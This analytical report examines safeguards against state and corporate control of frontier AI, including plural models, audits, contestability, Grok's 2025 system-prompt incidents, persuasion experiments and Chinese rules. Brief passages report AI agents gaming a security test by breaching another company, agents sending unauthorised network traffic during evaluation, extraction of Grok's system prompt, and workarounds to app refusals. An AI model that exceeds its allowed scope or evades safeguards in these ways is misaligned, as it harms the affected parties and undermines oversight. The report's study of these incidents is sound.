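# Safeguards against state and corporate control of frontier AI: plural models, independent audits and contestability

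## What concentrated control of AI means and how three safeguards are meant to work

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The best-known ones are large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, and a few private companies build nearly all of them. People use them to look things up, including things they disagree about, such as what a law does, whether a minister lied or how to vote. Whoever controls such a model has some influence over what many people read on those subjects. This influence is hard to see because each user gets a private answer.

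The controller may be the company that built the model or a government that has gained power over that company. This report covers three safeguards against both: several independent models, audits by outsiders, and ways for the public to challenge how the models behave.

An imagined case makes the safeguards easier to compare. A country will vote on Sunday on whether to leave a trade bloc. On Wednesday night, someone changes its most popular AI assistant so that users who ask about the referendum get the full case for leaving but only one short line on the case for staying. Nothing in the answer is false, and nobody announces the change. Who could have done this, who would notice, and could anyone undo it before the vote?

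### How a developer shapes a model's answers

A developer can shape a model's answers at four main points, the deepest of which is the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text, so the choice of text determines what the model can draw on. In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2023), Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked ChatGPT for the three most important people of the nineteenth century, and one answer named Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Abraham Lincoln. The list is reasonable but narrow. Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) explains that the training data are mostly in English and the method favours whatever turns up most often. The result did not require any intent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the same way, a model that learned mostly from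 newspapers in favour of leaving might lean towards leaving without anyone deciding that it should. A developer could also choose slanted data on purpose, but the effect would reach users only with the next trained model, usually months later.

Post-training follows this first learning. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This stage largely determines the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles contested questions. If raters followed guidelines that favoured answers treating leaving as the mainstream view, thousands of answers that nobody wrote by hand would change. The work takes days or weeks, plus testing.

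The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is a set of standing plain-language instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. An employee with the right access can rewrite it in minutes, and every conversation after that starts from the new version. Most users never see it. Filters are separate programs that check a question or an answer and block or replace it, and they are about as quick to change. A filter could hold back any answer that mentions a particular opinion poll.

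So the Wednesday-night change was most likely made to the system prompt or a filter, unless the company had a retrained model ready to swap in. This is difficult for outsiders to check, because the layers a developer can change fastest also leave the least evidence outside the company.

Users are badly placed to notice when an AI assistant changes sides. Shur-Ofry argues that this is because they see one synthesised answer rather than a list of sources, cannot see the human choices behind it, tend to defer to machines, and are inclined to trust a polite conversational manner. The change is also harder to spot than a newspaper's because it can happen across a million separate conversations rather than in pages that all readers see. Experiments have found that slanted models can shift opinion, which is why it matters who controls them.

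### Corporate control and capture by the state

Corporate control means that a company, or the person who controls it, decides a model's behaviour without an effective outside check. This is roughly the present arrangement. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), private firms make many of the most consequential decisions: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Some of the people in charge are uncomfortable with this. Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident."

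Here, capture by the state means that a government gains the power to decide what a model says or who may use it. In political science, "state capture" usually means the reverse, that private interests take control of a government. In the related case of regulatory capture, an industry sways the agency meant to regulate it. With AI, control could run in either direction. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists the tools each side has. Governments have regulation, antitrust enforcement, taxation, purchasing, bans, export controls and, in the extreme case, nationalisation. Companies have lobbying, political donations, regulatory capture and governments' dependence on their cloud computers.

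For control over a model's answers, four government levers matter most, and they reach different layers:

- Law can reach all of them. A statute can forbid certain training material, require a filter on certain subjects or set duties for how a model treats political questions. It is slow and public, and courts can usually review it.
- Purchasing works through contract terms. An agency buys only models that meet its conditions, which mostly concern post-training and the system prompt. A company that does not want to maintain two versions may give everyone the government's one.
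- Licensing gives officials a decision before release, when the company has most to lose from a delay.
- Informal pressure is a phone call, a threat or a promise. It suits the system prompt and the filters, because the company can comply the same evening and nobody needs to write anything down.

If a minister wanted an AI model's answers about a referendum changed within days, only a phone call to the developer would be fast enough. A call also leaves the least evidence for a court or journalist to examine.

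Licensing divides people the most. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei, describes his proposal that the federal government could block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The piece treats this as regulatory capture, a way to shut out cheaper and open-source competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei believes Silicon Valley libertarians see capture in every regulation, while people outside that circle see a restraint on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because the answer depends on what the regulation contains. That seems right, and it also applies to state power. The power to block models that can help design a weapon differs from the power to block models that give unwelcome answers, although the same office might hold both.

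Government control also varies in degree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a spectrum that ends with a single project, under direct state control, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. In such a project, the company and the government are the same controller, so neither can check the other.

### Plurality: several models, or several views in one

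Plurality means that several models or viewpoints are available and do not depend on one controller. It can be external, with several independent providers, or internal, with one model or institution that represents several viewpoints.

Shur-Ofry's principle of multiplicity covers both. Under this principle, AI systems should expose users to the existence of other answers and narratives, or at least alert them to it. She argues that the usual principles of AI regulation do not achieve this. An explanation of how a model reached its answer does not help a user who is satisfied with the answer and never asks for one. Rules against bias mostly protect individuals from discrimination, whereas this harm builds up slowly across a whole society. She also does not think letting users customise the model would solve the problem, since a customised model still gives a single answer, probably one that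 agrees with what the user already thinks.

On the internal side, she proposes "multiplicity by design". Two simple measures are a button to regenerate an answer and tentative wording, both of which remind the user that other answers exist. For example, one of ChatGPT's other replies about the nineteenth century began with the caveat that importance depends on one's criteria, then gave names. Hebrew University adds a control that lets users raise the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. Harder steps include using training data from more languages and cultures, and perhaps some departure from next-word prediction. On the external side, she proposes "second AI opinions", competing models that a user can consult as a patient consults another doctor. The version published in the Indiana Law Journal, Shur-Ofry (2025), also stresses teaching users how these systems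 work, so that they know to ask for other answers.

External plurality can limit a company's power when users or reporters put the same question to two assistants, notice that the answers differ, and publicise the difference or switch assistants. The company then loses users or reputation, and the prospect of that loss may deter it from altering the answers. In the referendum case, this process could start on Thursday morning, but it would show only that the two assistants disagree. To know which one changed, someone must have kept Tuesday's answers.

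Plurality fails as a safeguard if the models are not independent or if users cannot or will not switch. Models that look independent may not be. Shur-Ofry's list of ChatGPT's early competitors includes Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and so would not have provided much of a second opinion. How much rival models differ is also an open question. She cites research suggesting that the cost of data and computing power will leave the field to a few very large firms, and she points to public broadcasting as a precedent for a public model. Many countries run a public channel beside the private ones because entry was expensive and broadcasters had a large influence on opinion. That remedy replaces some corporate control with state control, and whether it helps depends on how well the broadcaster, or the public model, is insulated from ministers. If a government pressures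 every provider in the country at once, plurality inside the country does little. An open-weight model, one whose learned parameters the developer has published, would still help anyone who already had a copy on their own machine, because nobody can change that copy overnight.

Internal plurality may help against accidental narrowness, but it is weaker against deliberate control. The company that builds balanced answers into its model can remove them with the same edit that tilts the model's answers on the referendum.

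### Independent audit

In an independent audit, people outside a developer's control assess the developer or its model against a stated standard. Shur-Ofry quotes the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen to the effect that no neutral vantage point exists in training an AI system, so an auditor cannot simply measure a model's distance from neutral and needs a stated standard instead. For the referendum, a testable standard might be that the model gives each side's main arguments at similar length and treats mirrored questions alike.

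An auditor's findings depend on access. In an output audit, the auditor sees only the model's answers. An auditor who had been asking a fixed set of referendum questions every day would notice the change on Thursday. An annual audit would reveal it long after the vote, or never if the company restored the old prompt on Monday. An output audit can establish that answers shifted, but it can't easily establish whether anyone intended the shift. An auditor with access to internal records could read the new system prompt and see who approved it and when.

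Access is not enough either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while it can still change the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Amodei modelled his plan on bank supervision. They reply that bank supervision works because of three things the plan leaves out: the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has known steps for escalating from question to warning to order, and the final step carries the power to act. They found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

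Their own evidence suggests some caution about supervisors with every power, too. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They also give a case of slow detection from inside an AI company. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, and they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. These were people with full access to their own systems. A two-month lag in one incident does not make a general rule, but an audit with anything like that lag would be no use to voters on Sunday. (Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which is a reason to look harder at their remedies than at their diagnosis.)

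Audits fail when the auditor cannot see the relevant layer or when the findings have no consequences. They also fail when the company chooses and pays the auditor, a familiar problem in accounting.

### Contestability

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to learn of a decision about a model, challenge it and have it changed. The fullest treatment for AI is *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Internet Policy Review, 2024), by Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor. They observe that nearly every AI company professes to serve the public interest, but nobody agrees on what the public interest is. If its meaning is always open to dispute, they reason, people outside the company need a standing way to dispute it. Consultations run by the company do not provide one, because the company picks the questions and may ignore the answers. Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions.

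People need to be able to organise. Most existing appeal procedures handle individual complaints, such as a removed post or a refused loan. They fit the referendum case badly because the injury is to the electorate. No single voter can show much injury from reading a lopsided paragraph, and a court may turn away a claimant who cannot show any. Cohen and Suzor therefore want groups to have formal standing at every stage from rule-writing to enforcement, rather than only at the company's invitation.

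Cohen and Suzor argue that power needs to be separated among many semi-autonomous powers that check each other, an idea they borrow from the criminologist John Braithwaite. "Semi-autonomous" means independent enough to object but still subject to scrutiny. Inside a company these powers might be safety auditors or engineers with professional duties; outside it, they might be customers, suppliers and regulators. A single body with a veto does not separate power in this way. In 2023 the non-profit board that oversaw OpenAI dismissed CEO Sam Altman without giving persuasive reasons, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back. Internal checks also tend to be fragile. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner, and Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Cohen and Suzor suggest protecting internal oversight roles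 by statute.

Cohen and Suzor count government purchasing among the useful outside checks, since an agency can write public values into its contracts. The dangers of state and corporate control overlap most clearly here, because a government can use the same contract clause to make a company treat both sides fairly or to make it favor one. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups enforce or test such contracts in court, which would help somewhat because it gives a role to someone other than the government and the company.

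People also need independent information, because they have no basis for a challenge if the company is the only source on how its system behaves. Published audit reports, public databases where users report bad outputs, and something like freedom-of-information rights against AI firms would all help. In the referendum example, a public database of answers might be the most valuable of these, since it could include both Tuesday's answer and Thursday's.

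Contestability therefore depends on people learning of the change, a group bringing a complaint, and a body with authority ordering the company to reverse it. Nobody complains about a change they don't know about, and a complaint brings only publicity unless some body can order a reversal. Cohen and Suzor's best example of success is Robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. Direct complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission together exposed it. These channels reinforced each other, but the process took years. A referendum can't wait that long and is hard to rerun, so contestability protects one only if some body can issue a temporary order within a day or two. Otherwise its value lies in making a similar change riskier for anyone tempted to make one later.

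### Several centres of control, and the cost of dividing it

Each safeguard depends on the others. Rival firms give auditors something to compare, auditors give complainants evidence, and complainants give regulators a reason to act. Political theorists call such an arrangement polycentric. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as several partly independent centres that watch one another, each with its own means of influence. The argument for it is that anyone seeking control must win over every centre. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes these centres as dispersed veto points that make central manipulation harder. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace the idea to James Madison and the American constitution, which divided power among institutions with reasons to resist each other.

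*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to the number of frontier developers. It argues that rivals have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, including secret loyalties, where someone covertly builds a model to serve them. A single project would have fewer such watchers. It would also grow closer to the government, since officials have limited attention and there is only one president. Its charter could include checks and balances, but these would rest on policy rather than competitive survival, so its leaders could more easily go back on them. Forethought calls the note rough and its conclusion, that centralisation is probably bad overall, very uncertain. None of these works measures whether divided control prevents manipulation of AI, and *From Firms to Computation* leaves developing such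 measures to future work.

Dividing control is not safe by default either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that spreading powerful capabilities widely raises the question of whether anyone can monitor them. The main objection to divided control follows from this. Suppose a company's new model could give real help in making a biological weapon, and three competitors are weeks from matching it. If the company stops alone, it loses its position and the others carry on. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay against centralisation, grants that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on safety.

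This stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents, trying to raise their score on a security test, breached the AI firm Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) then described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by refusing to cooperate even though all would do better if all cooperated. Altman said that the industry might have to pace development. Competition was also pushing people in the companies to turn to the state. That same week, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

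American antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreement among competitors to stop releasing products looks like a restriction of output, which courts usually condemn without hearing its justification. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk but also achieves little. A formal agreement with triggers, verification and penalties might work, but those features would serve as proof of an unlawful agreement. A version in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor falls in between.

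The reply is that developers can act together quickly without a common owner. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a statute requiring every developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because firms that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon and suggests clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies in the meantime. Forethought also argues that regulation could temper a race among several projects without merging them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that distributed systems handle sudden shocks poorly and accept temporary centralisation, but they want emergency powers to expire unless renewed.

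This reply has merit, but it gives a government the power to halt AI work. How much that matters depends on how narrowly the law defines the power. The stop authority that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose covers a short published list of activities: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The list does not cover what a model tells people about a referendum. A looser test, such as whether a model is "responsible" or "in the national interest", could easily cover such answers. Even under the narrow list, an official who can delay a release can let a company know, without writing it down, which answers would shorten the wait.

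## Grok and the power of a company's owner over a model's answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and controls. It works as a separate app and inside X, the social network Musk also owns, where anyone can tag it under a post and ask whether a claim is true. Musk calls it "maximally truth-seeking" and presents it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. Its political answers changed abruptly several times in 2025. Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders could see the changes and partly work out why they happened.

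### The incidents of 2025

In February, a week after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed cited an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to VentureBeat, a user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the instruction in the system prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He wrote that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out and that Musk was never involved. He also thought the episode showed the system working, since users could read the prompt. He has a point, but one employee had changed what Grok told everyone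 about the company's owner without needing anyone else's approval.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a reply that never mentions baseball, although the user had asked about a baseball player's pay. The reply also mentioned that South African courts had called the claim "imagined," so the edit made Grok raise the subject but did not fully determine what it concluded. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so out of place.

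The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, and that it had reversed the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes. Many people suspected Musk because he was promoting the same claim about South Africa at the time, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and, as IT-Online reported, to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change.

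The July incident began with edits that xAI made on purpose. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the 4 July weekend, the company added two published instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users saw more right-leaning answers, including one that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental." On the same day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler."

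xAI's later explanation was technical. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. This fits Czopek's chronology, in which Grok's account was disowning the posts by about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. Musk's own explanation was different. He first wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent "several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" and blamed the underlying model. His post is the plainest evidence that the owner works on Grok's instructions himself.

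After xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the programmer Simon Willison heard that the model looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, a problem that nobody seems to have deliberately built into it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought a subscription and asked for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel." When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine." When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

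The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok could infer from its training that Musk owned xAI, and used his views as a guide when asked for its own. On 15 July, six days after release, xAI confirmed roughly this and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to reason independently of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of itself. The new line patched over behaviour the model had learned. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also found a developer's note, dated 13 July, promising a fix to the underlying model.

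### Routine edits and how far they reached

The ordinary edits made between these four visible failures may reveal more about an owner's power. A user once asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation." According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk replied that he would "fix that by morning," and the new answer was "low fertility rates," a favourite concern of his.

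The New York Times tested whether such changes formed a pattern. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the connection that software developers use. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

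The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, in the same test, a version of Grok for businesses that ran without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests the prompt caused much of the slant. The prompt also gave xAI only imprecise control. Around 6 July, xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect. It withdrew the instruction after the Hitler posts and restored it on 15 July, while many answers on social issues moved away from Musk's views.

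Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok, despite its right-wing image, gave the most left-wing answers to contentious questions among the major models released by late summer 2025. This finding and the Times's can both be true, since the Times measured how Grok's answers changed over a few months and Free Systems compared models with each other. Musk seems to have found the prompt inadequate. In June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. If he used such material, the slant would be in the model itself, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

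### What published system prompts reveal and leave hidden

Publishing prompts did help. A reader could find the July instructions about media bias and political incorrectness on GitHub, date them and compare them with Grok's behaviour. The Times could rerun old versions because it had the old instructions. When prompts are published, anyone with an API account who suspects that an assistant has changed can run the same kind of test, although it only covers changes to the prompts.

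But the public has to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it quoted an instruction telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this text does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributes this to a manual publishing process and suggests updating GitHub automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI would still run the automation, so outsiders could not confirm that nothing else reached the model.

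Asking a model for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, appeared to refuse to reveal its prompt. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display bug, and that the text other users had extracted might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt. Anthropic keeps a more orderly record, an archive of prompts for the Claude app that goes back to July 2024, according to Willison (2026), who used it to build a version history showing what changed between models. This archive is also limited, because Anthropic decides what goes into it.

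A study from October 2026 shows how much of what shapes a model's answers can be missing from any published prompt. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races for Congress and governor. It asked each question three times through the API, with web search on, and told the models to give one name without hedging. 林 (2026) calculated the results from the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%) and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). These percentages exclude hundreds of refusals by each model.

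When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This version changed both the search setting and the wording, but a smaller test of 30 races without search gave a similar contrast. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Parikh as concluding that GPT's choice is largely in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. Grok's answers cited a conservative Christian voter guide 39% of the time and X 41%. Search therefore gives an owner another way to tilt a model's answers, and Grok's owner also owns X, one of its main sources.

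Convovo had added no system prompt, but each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These might be political instructions or merely directions for using the search tool. The company behind Grok promised more than a year ago to let the public review its prompts, but nobody outside the company can tell which they are.

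The study does not show what ordinary users see. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports a statement from OpenAI objecting that the API does not reflect the experience of using ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple workarounds produced similar recommendations in the apps. A model's political lean also does not prove that its owner wanted it. Musk has given hundreds of millions of dollars to Republican campaigns, but GPT's stronger lean towards Democrats could come from its training without any decision by OpenAI's management.

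### Whether a slanted model moves its users

An owner's control over a model's answers matters less if the answers do not change anyone's mind. Most experiments test models that openly try to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The models were instructed to argue for a given side of one of 707 issues.

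Talking to a leading company's model moved people's views by roughly 9 to 12 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The effect was 11.8 points for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 9.1 for Grok 3. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, a larger gap than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

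So the layers that a developer can change cheaply are also the ones that most increase a model's persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Owners of small models can have this power too. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply of a small open-weight model. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, around the level of the older GPT-4o.

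*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, studied a situation closer to ordinary use of Grok than a debate is. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral model while they formed opinions on little-known policies and divided up a city budget. Those given a liberal or conservative model tended to move towards its views, even when these went against their own party. But people have weak views on policies they have barely heard of, and the tasks required participants to consult the model.

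Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden steering in conditions much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned one group to a version that, for eight weeks, argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

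Eight weeks of hidden steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as a referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month. They estimated that the hidden steering shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and that the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

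Hidden steering had little effect mainly because the model seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the steered group had seen any mention of it, although the researchers had picked the subject because it connects with jobs and money. After they added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, the share reached only 60%. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building over time.

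Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need open persuasion to change many minds, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. That seems right when a model has to covertly introduce a topic, but it fits the previous section's referendum example less well because users raise the topic themselves. Another test in the same study is closer to that example. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An owner who tilts the answers to questions people already ask may therefore have several times the effect that the headline result implies.

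None of this shows that a chatbot changes opinions permanently. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Outside an experiment, people would also hear from friends, opponents and rival media in the days before a vote. The votes in Velez's study were hypothetical, and eight weeks is too short to show what years with one assistant would do. Audience size also limits the effect. Begeek cites a Pew survey in which 8% of Americans reported using chatbots for election information, and no single company reaches all of these users. Even if every one of them had a conversation as persuasive as the open one in Velez's study, the whole electorate would shift by less than two points, though that could still decide a close vote.

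### Who could have stopped the change

The only internal check that xAI described was code review. In February an employee acted without it, in May someone bypassed it, and in July it failed to keep discarded instructions out of a live product. Stricter review would help against a careless or rogue employee but would do little against Musk, since the reviewers work for him. No outside body had authority over him either. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as profit. SpaceX, another company that Musk controls, took over xAI in February 2026.

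A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, sits above OpenAI's management, at least formally. It appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs the business, and its own board chooses its own members. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, and they obtained commitments in return. Under the Delaware attorney general's published statement, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

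These powers are considerable, but the two boards had nearly the same members when the new structure began, so one was less likely to overrule the other. The best-known use of the non-profit's authority is still from 2023, when its board briefly removed Sam Altman.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also works through the company's board. According to the company's 2023 description, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company, and the trustees select their successors after consulting the company. The trust has appointed directors including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the investors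 it might need to resist could also weaken it.

Neither body was designed to catch an edit to a system prompt. They choose directors, and OpenAI's committee can block a release, but an overnight change to an existing product involves neither a board appointment nor a release. It is also unclear whether lopsided answers about a referendum would count as a safety issue. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who objected to such an edit could still complain to people who have power over the chief executive, and a chief executive who kept ordering such edits would risk losing the job. This deterrent is slow, and neither company has publicly tested it on political answers. OpenAI's arrangement also gives two elected state officials leverage over the company, which they could in principle use to press for answers they prefer.

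### The newspaper owner's defence

Many newspaper owners have set their papers' political line, and most democracies accept this. Musk's defenders can argue that he has the same right, especially since Brookings concedes that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to remove political bias entirely. Free Systems reports that even Democrats agree that most chatbots lean left. If they do, an owner who wants a different kind gives users more choice. There are also historical reasons to distrust licensing, the obvious remedy. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, notes that licensing printers in England led to a near-monopoly for a London guild that lasted almost two centuries.

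This is a good defence of an open political line. It covers the July instructions about media bias and political incorrectness, however badly they turned out, because Musk had announced his aim and xAI had published the text. It does not cover the February instruction, because nobody had told users that Grok, a product advertised as truth-seeking, was leaving out sources critical of its owner when they asked who spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that instruction, as it did in May, rather than claiming an owner's right to give it. It also said that consulting Musk's views, as Grok 4 did, was wrong for a truth-seeking AI.

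Disclosure also changes how people respond. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a model tried to correct their misconceptions. It persuaded them less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. Newspaper readers routinely adjust for bias in this way, but chatbot users can't if the bias is hidden from them. The warning made people in this experiment more resistant to accurate corrections, but disclosure lets users decide for themselves how much to trust a model.

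The US Federal Trade Commission has taken up the idea that hidden steering deceives consumers, though The New Republic complains in an opinion piece that the agency's statement mentions xAI only in a footnote about advertising. A rule against hidden steering could let an owner run a conservative or progressive chatbot while still forbidding the February instruction. Similarly, people who accept a partisan newspaper would object if they learned that its owner had secretly ordered the staff to ignore every source critical of him.

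## Government rules on what models may say in China and the United States

Nobody outside xAI had the authority to stop a change to Grok's answers. In China, a government agency has that authority over nearly every chatbot open to the public, and companies must satisfy the agency before they launch. The United States has nothing comparable, but since 2025 the Trump administration has used federal purchasing and consumer protection law to try to influence how models treat political subjects.

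### China's tests for chatbots

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans obscenity, ethnic hatred and harmful false information. Chinese officials treat all of these restrictions as matters of safety. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) note in *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that a draft standard for training data also defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well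 as protecting people from physical harm.

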